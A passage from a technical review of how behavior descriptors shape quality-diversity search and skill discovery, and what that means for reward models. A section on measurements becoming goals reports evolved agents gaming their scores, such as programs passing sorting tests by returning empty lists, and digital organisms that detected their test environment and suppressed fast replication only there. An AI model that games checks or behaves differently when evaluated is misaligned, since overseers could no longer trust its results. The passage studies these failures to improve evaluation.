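Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, made this idea precise. They define a candidate's descendant fitness probability as the chance that its descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of mutations. Two candidates with the same probabilities have the same prospects, so exploring both wastes effort.

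| | Same descriptor | Different descriptors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same prospects | Saves effort | Search explores both for no benefit |
| Different prospects | Search may overlook the better one | Search can tell them apart |

The lower left case is sometimes worth accepting. Kistemaker and Whiteson predicted that merging candidates with different prospects can speed up the search only if those prospects differ only slightly and the old descriptors were far apart. Novelty search already treats candidates with nearby descriptors as much alike, so merging them does little to speed it up.

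One experiment used a grid of 100 by 100 cells. A candidate consisted of four points that all started in one corner, and the task was to get the first point to the opposite corner. The other three points had no effect on success. When the descriptor included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations. When it included only the first, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average. The irrelevant points made the search spend its time on differences that didn't matter. Irrelevant inputs also harmed the reward models of Tien and colleagues, but by leading them to learn false correlations.

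Kistemaker and Whiteson then folded the grid in half, so that each cell shared a descriptor with its mirror image. Folding along the diagonal from start to goal merges cells with the same prospects of reaching the goal, and it cut the average to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal makes the descriptor space equally small, but only six of 70 runs succeeded. That fold gives the goal the same descriptor as the starting corner, so the descriptor doesn't distinguish reaching the goal from staying at the start.

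Their results in mazes were less clear. They compared final position with a descriptor that recorded the robot's position eight times during the run. Final position worked better in the medium maze. In the hard maze the two did not differ significantly, which they attribute to a high correlation between the robot's earlier positions and its last one. If the eight positions are highly correlated, the longer descriptor separates few behaviors that the shorter one merges. This may also explain why Lehman and Stanley could record 400 numbers without harm. Their own explanation was that their algorithm starts with small networks and so finds simple behaviors before erratic ones.

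A third maze, shaped like a star, didn't fit the pattern. The correlation there was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, so final position should have done better, but it did substantially worse. Many robots got stuck in the maze's narrow corridors and stopped in almost the same place after taking different paths. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that the whole path may have affected what a robot's descendants could do, but they didn't settle the question.

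Prospects are also impossible to compute for a realistic task, and anyone who could compute them would already know the solution. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the problem. One response is to learn the descriptor. Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016) did this in mazes, and their learned descriptors outperformed hand-coded ones.

### Descriptors that track quality and descriptors that don't

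In the maze, a search that keeps finding new final positions will eventually find the goal. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, call a descriptor like final position aligned with quality. They expect a descriptor to be well aligned if each of its values goes with a narrow range of quality and neighboring values allow similar quality.

Many descriptors that people care about are not aligned. An engineer may want walking robots with two, four and six legs, but adding legs doesn't in itself make a robot walk better. *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) had already found, in an easier maze, that alignment affects how well QD algorithms perform. The 2016 experiments tested whether unaligned descriptors stop working altogether when the task gets hard.

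They compared two descriptors:

- **Endpoint:** the robot's final position, which is aligned.
- **Direction:** whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west during each fifth of the run. This is unaligned, and it has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible values.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley ran each of 15 combinations of algorithm and descriptor 20 times in three mazes. The small maze has one trap around the starting point. The two larger mazes, called gauntlets, chain several hard mazes together, and the symmetric gauntlet is the harder of the two. The researchers graded every result by its variety in direction, whichever descriptor drove the search. They took the best robot found for each of the 1,024 direction patterns, scored it from 0 to 1,000, with higher scores for a shorter remaining drive to the goal, and added up the scores.

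In the small maze, searches driven by direction did well and searches driven by endpoint did comparatively poorly, as one might expect when the results are also scored by direction. But in the symmetric gauntlet, searches driven by endpoint produced a better collection of direction patterns than searches driven by direction. Direction-driven searches were also significantly worse at solving the gauntlets than a plain search for closeness to the goal. Only one direction-driven algorithm found any solutions in the symmetric gauntlet, and it found two in 20 runs.

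A robot can produce any direction pattern without leaving a trap. Three MAP-Elites runs in the small maze show this. Most MAP-Elites runs there scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, but these three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Their archives were full, but many cells held robots that had driven around inside the trap, facing each required direction at the required time. In the worst archive, the average robot scored about 411 out of 1,000.

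Someone who looked only at which cells were full would have rated the good and bad archives equally. A reward model given only the direction descriptor could not reliably tell good behavior from bad either, because a robot that solves the maze and one that circles in the trap can have the same pattern of directions. The endpoint descriptor avoids this problem if quality means distance from the goal, since each endpoint has exactly one distance, but not if people also care about the route.

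Using both descriptors was the best remedy in these experiments. The most consistent method, which was among the best in all three mazes, kept separate novelty scores for endpoint and direction and made robots with similar direction patterns compete on quality. Joining the two descriptors into one list is simpler, but if endpoint had 100 cells, a joint archive would need 102,400 cells.

Pugh, Soros and Stanley also suggest a test of whether a descriptor is aligned enough to help. A descriptor passes if novelty search using it alone solves the task more often than a search that aims directly at the goal. The direction descriptor fails in both gauntlets.

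### The robot that walked on its elbows

A descriptor can also reveal behavior that its designers had ruled out. One example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In 2015, Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage such as a broken leg. They used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect many different gaits in advance, so that the damaged robot could search among them for one that still worked.

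Their descriptor had six numbers, one for the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. For every combination, the algorithm looked for the fastest gait. The team assumed that it would find nothing for the combination in which all six feet touched the ground 0% of the time. But it found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so any foot contact before the robot settled into this gait didn't count.

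The team found this gait partly because the descriptor gave it its own cell, where it didn't have to be faster than an ordinary walk to be kept. The cell also had a clear meaning, so it was obviously strange that a gait had filled it, and the team watched the video. Training a single policy for speed would never have produced a slower elbow walk. If the team had rewarded low foot contact, perhaps as a sign of light steps, the elbow walk would have earned the highest possible score.

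The same six numbers don't show which feet are on the ground at the same time. If each foot touches the ground half the time, the robot might be moving three legs at a time while the other three support it, or hopping on all six at once. Both gaits belong in the same cell, and MAP-Elites would keep whichever was faster. Someone who needed a smooth ride for a camera could not tell from the descriptor which gait the archive held.

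Lehman and colleagues recount a similar surprise with a robot arm. MAP-Elites searched for ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. The algorithm found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the gripper open around it. The arm could then carry the box to many positions.

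| Descriptor | What it helped reveal | What it cannot distinguish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final position in a maze | Ways out of the dead ends | Different routes to the same place |
| Direction faced in each fifth of the run | Different styles of driving | Solving the maze and circling in a trap |
| Time each foot touches the ground | Walking on elbows | Stepping and hopping with equal foot contact |
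| Final position of a box | A disabled gripper that could still grasp | Careful and violent ways of moving the box |

### One lucky run

The same policy can produce a different descriptor on every run, because real robots slip, sensors are noisy and many policies act partly at random. Basic MAP-Elites runs each new policy once and files it under whatever descriptor that run produced.

A policy for the six-legged robot might walk normally in 99 runs out of 100. In the remaining run, it trips, lands on its back and slides down a slope with its feet in the air. If the algorithm evaluates the policy on that run, it files the policy under "no foot contact", where it stays until a faster policy replaces it. This is unlikely for any one policy, but a search tries many. With 300 such policies, the chance that at least one ends up in the wrong cell is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An engineer who later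 picks that policy because all six feet are damaged will find that it still uses those feet in almost every run.

Luck also inflates the quality scores. Suppose 100 policies compete for a cell, each with a true speed of 10 cm per second. If measured speeds vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's recorded speed will average about 12.5. A newcomer with a true speed of 12 would lose to that record about 69% of the time, even though it is faster. The algorithm doesn't test the occupant again, so the inflated score isn't corrected.

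The obvious remedy is to run every policy several times and average the results. With 25 runs each, the standard deviation falls to a fifth and the winner's recorded speed drops to about 10.5, but a budget of a million runs then covers only 40,000 policies. Repeating the test only for policies that would win a place takes fewer runs. If one in 20 would, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.2 runs per policy. However, this rejects good policies whose first run was unlucky. Another option, mentioned by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, is to keep several solutions in each cell, so that one lucky result need not displace all the others.

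Averaging doesn't always give a sensible descriptor. If a robot turns left in half its runs and right in the other half, its average final position is in the middle, where no run ends.

### Learning a score over a chosen descriptor

Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, avoid this problem by describing a policy with the whole distribution of its descriptors. They also learn a function that scores those descriptors, which makes their method the closest in this group to a reward model. It works as follows:

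1. A person chooses an embedding map Φ, which turns each trajectory into a short description, and a way to measure distance between descriptions.
2. Two policies each run many times, which gives two clouds of points.
3. The algorithm estimates the Wasserstein distance between the clouds. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one cloud to turn it into the other.
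4. In doing so it learns two test functions, λ₁ and λ₂, which score descriptions.
5. Training adds the first policy's test function to its ordinary reward.

When smoothing is slight, the distance is approximately

W(π₁, π₂) ≈ average of λ₁(Φ(τ)) over runs of π₁ − average of λ₂(Φ(τ)) over runs of π₂

where τ is a trajectory. Take a robot that stops one meter to the left or one meter to the right with equal probability, and another that always stops in the middle. Their average positions are equal, but the Wasserstein distance is 1, because every run of the first robot has to move by one meter. The test function λ(x) = |x|, used for both policies, gives the first robot an average of 1 and the second an average of 0, so it recovers the distance exactly.

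In training, a trajectory's score is R(τ) + β·λ₁(Φ(τ)), where R is the ordinary reward. In this report's notation, Φ is φ and λ₁ is part of g. A positive β pushes the policy away from earlier behavior, and a negative β pulls it toward a chosen example. A person chooses Φ but makes no judgments after that. The test functions measure how unusual a behavior is compared with another policy's, so only R distinguishes good behavior from bad.

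Pacchiano and colleagues tested a simpler version of the deceptive maze, in which a simulated point and a four-legged robot each had to reach a goal behind a barrier and were penalized at every step for their distance from the goal. Heading straight for the goal reduces the penalty at first but leaves them stuck at the barrier. Their method pushed each new policy away from the previous two, and it was the only method tested that reached the goal in both tasks. Another method also rewarded novelty but treated each policy as having a single fixed descriptor.

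The choice of Φ mattered a lot. For the point, they tried three maps:

| Embedding map | Did the point get past the wall? |
| --- | --- |
| Final state | Yes |
| Reward-to-go: for each moment, the total reward from then on | Yes |
| All states in the run, joined into one list | No |

The list of all states contains the final state, so it failed despite having more information. It has about 300 numbers (six for each of 50 steps), fewer than the 400 that caused no trouble in Lehman and Stanley's maze, so length alone can't explain the failure. The search algorithms also differed, and Pacchiano and colleagues ran each version only five times, so this comparison can't identify the cause. They used reward-to-go for the four-legged robot because they found that it couldn't learn to walk without it.

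They also used the method to keep a policy close to its previous version during training, describing each policy by a list of its actions. This beat a standard penalty on all six of the main control tasks. In another test, a simulated swimmer learned faster when a negative β pulled it toward an expert. The only information about the expert was its reward-to-go, which records when rewards arrived but not how the expert moved. A swimmer that earned the same rewards with wild, damaging movements would have matched the expert's reward-to-go just as well.

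Pacchiano and colleagues propose using the same push to keep policies away from dangerous behavior, but they didn't test it. The method could work only if Φ separates dangerous runs from safe ones.

### When the measurement becomes the goal

In most of these experiments, the descriptor only sorted behaviors or rewarded them for being different. Lehman and colleagues' collection includes many cases in which researchers rewarded a measurement directly, as a reward model does. The group chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions partly because the results were surprising, so the collection shows in detail how such results happen but not how often.

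Krcah tried two scores for evolving jumping creatures, and both also rewarded creatures that didn't jump. The first score was the greatest height a creature's center of gravity reached. Some creatures jumped, but others evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. The second score was the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still would earn nothing. Some scores then rose nearly tenfold. The creatures that earned them had a heavy head on top of a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air without jumping.

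The second score described jumping better and eliminated the towers, but it still left out how the lowest block got off the ground. Recording the creature's height as a descriptor would have shown something odd in both cases, since a real jumper in the first experiment was only about 15 cm tall.

Checks on software have failed in similar ways. Researchers used GenProg, an algorithm that evolves repairs for faulty programs, to repair a number-sorting program. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, the score limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A test suite is a hand-designed descriptor with one entry per test, much like the rubrics now used for language models. These programs reached the desired values without performing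 their intended tasks.

In the most elaborate case, Ofria was studying how digital organisms (small self-copying programs) cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in an isolated environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then started rising again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment's. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing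 its single test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line in the normal environment and removing any organism as soon as it replicated faster than its ancestors.

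## Can descriptors be learned from behavior alone?

A hand-designed descriptor leaves out whatever its designer didn't think of. An algorithm can instead derive a descriptor from recordings of what policies did, without anyone saying which differences matter, but it still needs a rule for what to keep. Researchers have tried keeping information that helps reconstruct the recording, separates policies that spend their time in different situations, or lets a classifier tell one behavior from another.

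### Compressing the recording

*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes AURORA, a QD algorithm that learns its descriptor with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers (ten by default), which serve as the descriptor. The decoder reconstructs the recording from those numbers, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

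1. The algorithm picks policies from its collection, mutates copies of them, runs the copies and records their sensor data.
2. The encoder turns each recording into a descriptor.
3. A new policy joins the collection if its descriptor is far enough from the nearest one there, or if it performs better than similar policies.
4. At iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, the autoencoder trains further on the recordings of every policy in the collection.
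5. The updated encoder recomputes all the descriptors, and the search continues.

"Far enough" has no fixed meaning here, because each round of training can stretch or shrink the descriptor space. AURORA therefore adjusts its distance threshold d to keep the collection near a target size N:

d ← d × (1 + 0.000005 × (size − N))

If the target is 10,000 and the collection has grown to 12,000, this raises the threshold by 1%.

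Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with an otherwise matching algorithm that used a hand-coded descriptor. They ran each version 20 times on three simulated tasks.

| Task | What the encoder reads | Hand-coded descriptor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | A picture of the whole maze at the end of the run | Robot's final position |
| Six-legged robot | A picture from above at the end of the run | Robot's final position |
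| Air hockey | 50 successive positions of the puck | Puck's final position |

The researchers divided the hand-coded space into 1,600 cells and counted how many each method filled. AURORA came close to the hand-coded version in all three tasks, although each picture consists of 12,288 numbers and nothing in the algorithm specified that position mattered. However, the tests favored AURORA. Every recording contained the hand-coded descriptor, since the picture or the last puck coordinates showed the final position. The pictures also varied mainly in the robot's position, because the room never changed.

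AURORA also found behavior that the hand-coded descriptors did not capture. In air hockey it collected more varied puck paths to the same final position, though its policies were less energy-efficient. In some runs the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back, which shows up in a picture but not in a pair of coordinates. When Grillotti and Cully cut the descriptor from ten numbers to two, the robot still reached many positions but in fewer orientations.

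The pictures still reflect human choices, such as the camera angle and the decision to look only at the end. In a follow-up, *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (Grillotti and Cully, 2022), the encoder's input was the six-legged robot's joint angles, position and orientation, recorded ten times a second for three seconds. The comparison methods used three hand-coded descriptors, each designed for one task: final position for navigation, foot contact for fast walking, and final orientation for half-rolls.

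On each task, AURORA covered less of the space than the descriptor designed for that task, but it did at least as well as the descriptors designed for the other two. It also found a way to put the robot on its back, which searches that used final position or foot contact never did. A learned descriptor therefore looks like a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which task will matter. Someone who does know would probably do better with a good descriptor designed for that task.

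Grillotti and Cully describe what compression loses with an identity from information theory. If s is the recording, b its descriptor, and H the entropy (the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome), then

H(s) = H(b) + H(s | b)

Suppose eight recordings are equally common and the encoder maps two of them to each of four descriptors. Then H(s) is 3 bits, and the descriptor keeps 2 of them, losing the bit that distinguishes the two recordings in a pair. A search can fill all four descriptor values without finding both recordings in any pair. Training the autoencoder tends to reduce this information loss, but because it minimizes squared error, it tends to preserve numerically large differences.

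### Comparing where policies spend their time

AutoQD, the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, starts from the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. The method condenses this measure in a way that approximately preserves distances. For each state-action pair, written as one vector x, it computes D numbers called random Fourier features:

φᵢ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), for i = 1, …, D

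The algorithm draws the vectors wᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random once and then keeps them. Each feature is like a wave with a random direction and wavelength, laid over the space of situations. Two nearby situations sit at nearly the same height on every wave, while two distant ones match only by chance. A policy's embedding ψ is the discounted average of these features over its runs:

ψ(π) = average over runs of (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

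The distance between two embeddings approximates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two occupancy measures. With the kind of waves used here, the exact MMD is zero only if the measures are identical. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that a large approximation error becomes exponentially less likely as the number of runs and the number of features grow.

The last step of the published proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction, but a slightly weaker version of the result still holds. For non-negative a and b, |a − b|² ≤ |a² − b²|, so if the squared distance is off by at most 0.01, the distance is off by at most 0.1. The published argument would give 0.0025.

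The embedding would be a natural input for a reward model. A weighted sum η·ψ equals the (normalized) return under the step-by-step reward η·φ(s, a), so fitting η to comparisons would amount to fitting a Markov reward with D weights. Like Markov rewards, the expected embedding can't distinguish the robots Repeat and Switch, because they have the same occupancy measure. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suggest using their embeddings to infer rewards but tested them only in QD search.

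In their experiments D is 100, far too many dimensions for a grid. They look for the four directions in which the embeddings in the archive vary most, giving more weight to policies with higher returns. They rescale each direction so that the middle 90% of policies fall between −1 and 1, and refit the directions five times during a 500-iteration search. The weighting should stop failed policies from defining the descriptor, but removing it made no significant difference in a test on a two-legged walker.

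### How AutoQD compares

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested the methods on six simulated robots, with three random seeds each. To compute the first score in the table, they placed each method's policies in a grid of hand-designed descriptors and added up the returns (in units of 10,000).

The second score measures quality-weighted diversity by multiplying the policies' Vendi score by their average return, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Vendi score is an effective number of different policies. For ten policies, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 10 if they are completely dissimilar.

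| Robot | Score in the hand-designed space: AutoQD / hand-designed / AURORA | Quality-weighted diversity: AutoQD / hand-designed / AURORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 361 / 183 / 5.6 | 60.2 / 39.4 / 0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 / 24.9 / 11.4 | 1.35 / 2.07 / 2.39 |
| Hopper | 1.84 / 1.20 / 1.06 | 1.94 / 1.35 / 0.66 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 / 11.1 / 8.1 | 6.04 / 3.17 / 3.09 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 / 11.4 / 7.7 | 7.22 / 9.08 / 1.11 |
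| BipedalWalker | 6.1 / 1.8 / 3.0 | 5.16 / 0.81 / 1.12 |

AutoQD beat the hand-designed descriptors in their own space on all six robots. Part of this advantage may come from the size of the archives. Every search used ten cells per dimension, so AutoQD's four dimensions gave it 10,000 cells, while foot contact for a two-footed robot has two dimensions and only 100 cells. A score that sums returns over a finer grid favors the method that can keep more policies.

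The comparison on Ant is fairer because its four feet also give 10,000 cells. AutoQD's policies filled 2,046 cells of the scoring grid, while the hand-designed search filled 918. Endpoint-driven searches had a similar advantage over direction-driven ones in the symmetric gauntlet.

The second score should favor AutoQD, because it measures similarity with the same kind of embedding that AutoQD uses (with a separate, larger set of random features). But AutoQD scored lower than the hand-designed descriptors on Walker2d and lower than AURORA on HalfCheetah. Neither difference is certain with three seeds, and on Walker2d the standard error of AutoQD's score, 2.08, is larger than the difference.

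AURORA's results are surprising, since it had roughly matched hand-coded descriptors in its own paper. The most likely reason is a mismatch between what its encoder received and what the test measured. AURORA's own tests measured coverage by final position, and the encoder received data that showed it. In the AutoQD tests, the encoder received only the last state of each run, while the hand-designed space (except for Swimmer) recorded how often each foot touched the ground, and a robot's final pose gives very little information about that. Grillotti and Cully had noted that performance on foot-contact tasks would depend on the sensor data, and suggested an encoder built for sequences.

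But this can't be the whole explanation. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also tested a version of AURORA that takes every tenth state of the run as input. It beat the hand-designed descriptors on Hopper, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, but scored only 19 on Ant. Its Ant policies had a Vendi score of 1.9, so nearly all of them behaved alike. These tests also changed the search algorithm, using a fixed grid instead of AURORA's adjustable threshold, and no experiment separates the two causes.

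### Letting a later task choose the descriptor

Another approach is to try out descriptors and keep the useful ones. Grillotti and Cully describe a method by Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen that uses a set of training tasks to learn which descriptor would work best on a new task. Bossens, Mouret and Tarapore (2020) start with a set of predefined descriptors and search for the weighted combination whose archive best helps a robot recover from damage.

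People don't have to label individual behaviors, but they still choose the outer goal. A descriptor selected for damage recovery may drop differences that don't affect recovery, such as whether a gait scratches the floor. And if none of the predefined descriptors records scratches, no weighted combination of them can either.

### Rewarding skills for being distinguishable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, do without a reconstruction or a distance. Their method, DIAYN, trains one policy network that takes an extra input z, the number of a skill. At the start of each run the algorithm draws z at random, and the policy keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state s and estimates the probability q(z | s) that skill z produced it. The policy's reward at each step is

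log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that skill. With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 10%, which is no better than guessing, the reward is 0. At 50% it is 1.61, at 99% it is 2.29, and at 100% it is 2.30.

Without the constant second term, the reward could never be positive, and the best strategy would be to end each run as soon as possible.

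The reward is highest when the discriminator is certain. Suppose a robot stands still and its ten skills differ only in the angle of one knee, in steps of one degree. A person watching from a distance would see no difference, but a neural network can detect it easily, so every skill earns close to the maximum of 2.30 per step. Ten skills for running in different directions would earn no more.

The same point follows from the theory. Apart from a term for random actions, DIAYN maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information between states and skills:

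I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is fixed, so mutual information is highest when H(Z | S) = 0, meaning the skill can be identified from each state. Mutual information doesn't change under any invertible transformation of the states, so it would stay the same if every difference between the skills shrank by a factor of 1,000.

Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that skills could be distinguishable through trivial differences, so they gave the policy an extra reward for acting randomly. Random actions blur small differences, so the skills have to differ more to remain distinguishable. Their simulated cheetah learned to run forward and backward, flip and fall over, and their four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along curves. So the objective doesn't force skills to be trivial, but the randomness makes them differ only enough for the discriminator to tell them apart again.

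Later experiments found that many of the skills learned this way were trivial. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with DIAYN and DADS, another method based on mutual information. Continuous versions of both methods taught the ant to hold various poses in place. Both methods left the ant and the cheetah closer to where they started than a random policy did. In a hurdle task, the skills became less useful with further training, as posing replaced movement. A reward model that used the discriminator's output as its description would treat these poses as clearly different behaviors.

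One remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input. For a navigation task, Eysenbach and colleagues limited it to the ant's center of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the body went. This improved the results, but the center of mass is a hand-designed descriptor.

### Making larger differences count for more

The method of Park and colleagues, LSD, pays for distance instead. It learns a map φ from states to a small space, treats the skill z as a direction in that space, and rewards movement along it:

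maximize (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of the run. The constraint prevents φ from exaggerating small differences. If a robot's state changes by 0.02, φ can change by at most 0.02, so a slight bend of the knee earns almost nothing. To earn more, the robot has to change its state more.

The ant now traveled far in almost every direction. It also covered more ground with LSD than with any other method tested, including those given hand-picked position inputs.

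For the version with numbered skills, Park and colleagues used skill codes that average to zero, so a robot that behaves identically under every skill earns no reward on average. If the codes had a nonzero average, the robot could earn reward by running to the same distant spot whatever skill it had drawn.

LSD can also miss how an agent moves. On the ant, φ was almost uncorrelated with the leg-joint angles. The legs swing back and forth, so they add little to the distance between the first and last states. Two ants that reach the same place, one with a smooth gait and one with a violent gait, would therefore get much the same descriptor. When Park and colleagues gave φ up to five dimensions, it still recorded mainly where the ant went.

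Straight-line distance also treats all parts of the state alike. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, show the consequence with a robot arm that can push an object on a table. DIAYN and LSD moved the gripper around and ignored the object, because a gripper is easier to move. (LSD had moved objects in its own paper, but there it was told to look only at the object.)

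To fix this, they measure distance by how surprising a change is. They train a model to predict the next state from the current one under the robot's current skills, and use a distance that grows as the actual next state becomes less likely. For a single measurement, the distance is the squared gap between the actual and predicted values, divided by the usual variance. Suppose the gripper's movements typically differ from the prediction by 1 cm and the object's by 0.1 cm. A movement that differs from the prediction by 1 cm then counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object. As the robot gets better at moving the object, such movements become more common and count for less. With this distance, the arm learned to push the object in different directions without being told that the object mattered.

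Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about both kinds of objective in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*. They point out that neural networks can easily distinguish minor numerical differences, and that a robot arm moving at random can cover many states without doing anything meaningful. Their system uses a language model to describe each state and measures the distance between states by how much the descriptions differ, so two states with the same description have a distance of zero.

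In one example, the prompt specifies the distance between the arm and a cube until the arm reaches it, and then how far the cube has moved, so the robot learns to approach the cube and then push it. The prompt removes differences that nobody would mention, but it also determines which differences count, so the descriptor no longer comes from behavior alone.

### Sliding cheetahs and busy feet

AutoQD also measures distance, and its archives still filled up with variations that people would probably find uninteresting. On HalfCheetah, many of its policies slid along close to the ground using small, rapid leg movements. The archive looked diverse by both measures and filled 238 cells of the hand-designed grid, against 94 for the hand-designed search, but its average return was 903, against 2,526. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found that the behaviors varied mostly in how often and how fast the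 joints moved, and little in posture.

On Walker2d, the descriptor gave too much weight to the feet. Some policies tiptoed with their legs together and others shuffled with their legs apart. None of the inspected policies had learned to take large steps using the upper and lower joints together.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suggest that the search kept returning to behaviors that worked early for both robots. Sliding and foot movements are stable, so the search finds them soon. The next refit of the descriptor then picks the directions in which those policies differ, and the search fills the new cells with similar policies. Weighting by return can strengthen this loop, since a robot that merely stays upright does better than one that falls. With only four dimensions, the descriptor may also miss a kind of movement that few policies show yet. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis propose using more dimensions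 or occasionally clearing parts of the archive.

Filling an archive with near-identical gaits is a mild case of descriptor gaming, like driving off into empty space in the maze with two walls removed.

### Why small or rare harms drop out

AURORA and AutoQD both keep what varies most across the recordings, and harmful behavior may add very little variation. Suppose AURORA is trained on pictures of a vacuum robot, similar to the pictures in the maze task. The robot takes up 150 of the 12,288 numbers in each picture. In one run out of 100, it pushes dirt under the rug, leaving a bulge that changes six numbers. If each affected number changes by 1, leaving out the robot's position adds nearly 150 to the average squared error per picture, while leaving out the bulge adds 6 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.06. An encoder with little capacity will therefore keep the position and drop the bulge.

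Rescaling every measurement to the same variance only partly helps. Even if the bulge had its own sensor, it would contribute a variance of 1. Ten leg measurements that rise and fall together would form a single direction with a variance of 10, so a method that keeps the few largest directions would keep the leg direction ahead of the bulge.

AutoQD's distance similarly shrinks as a behavior becomes rarer. If a policy spends a fraction p of its discounted time on some new behavior and otherwise visits the same situations as before, the MMD between the old and new policies is p times the MMD between the old behavior and the new one. With AutoQD's features, the distance between the two policies is at most p√2, or about 0.014 for p = 0.01, however harmful the new behavior is.

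AutoQD also estimates each descriptor from only five runs, so it will usually miss a harm that occurs in one run out of 100. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found that their descriptors varied very little from run to run, and that two runs per policy worked almost as well as ten. This consistency makes it easier to put policies in the right cell, but such a test can't show whether the descriptors reflect very rare failures.

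Grillotti and Cully deliberately looked for unusual recordings by favoring policies whose recordings the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. On the six-legged robot, coverage rose faster at first but fell after 5,000 iterations. They suspect that outliers filled the collection and made the autoencoder worse.

Park and colleagues' surprise-based distance gives rare changes more weight without relying on reconstruction. A vacuum robot trained with it might well discover that it can break a vase. But the distance would rate a harmless twitch as just as large a change if it were equally improbable, because the recordings don't show which changes the owner would mind.

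## Can human or AI judgments supply the descriptors?

People can point out which differences between behaviors matter to them. They can look at three runs and judge whether the first is more like the second or the third. They can also describe the important differences in words and let a language model apply the description to each new behavior.

### Asking what is alike

Suppose three runs have descriptors z₁, z₂ and z₃, and an evaluator finds the first more like the second than the third. Ding and colleagues turn this answer into a triplet loss:

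max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here D is the distance between two descriptors and m is a margin. With m = 1, if the second run is 3 units from the first and the third is 1 unit from the first, the loss is 3. Training adjusts the function that computes the descriptors until the third run is at least 1 unit farther from the first than the second is, at which point the loss is zero.

The loss depends only on distances, so rotating or flipping the whole descriptor space doesn't change it. Answers to similarity questions contain no information about which end of the space is good. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists these questions among the kinds of feedback that teach a representation instead of a reward. Fitting a reward requires a second round of questions about which run is better.

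Similarity questions can also preserve differences that preference comparisons lose. Suppose a vacuum robot breaks a vase in one run and leaves half the dirt in another, and its owner finds the two equally bad. A reward model can fit this tie perfectly by treating the runs as identical. If the owner is instead asked which run is more like a third, in which the robot breaks a plate, the answer separates breakage from leftover dirt. Someone who collects vases could then use the same descriptor with a different scoring function g.

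### Asking during the search

Ding and colleagues alternate between asking questions and searching:

1. An evaluator answers similarity questions about randomly generated solutions.
2. The algorithm fits a descriptor of two numbers, each a weighted sum of the solution's features.
3. MAP-Elites searches with this descriptor.
4. After 10%, 25% and 50% of the iterations, the evaluator answers questions about solutions from the archive. The algorithm refits the descriptor, rebuilds the archive and continues.

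Each of the four rounds used a quarter of the questions. In two of the three tasks, a formula that compared final positions replaced the evaluator. These tasks used 1,000 questions about a simulated arm with ten joints and 200 about a robot in a maze. The table shows the percentage of position cells that each search filled.

| Task and what counts | Learned from answers | Hand-designed (final position) | Best of four AURORA versions |
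| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, every solution found | 77.3 | 79.5 | 63.2 |
| Arm, final archive | 59.9 | 79.5 | 20.3 |
| Maze, every solution found | 51.3 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| Maze, final archive | 27.2 | 52.6 | 23.7 |

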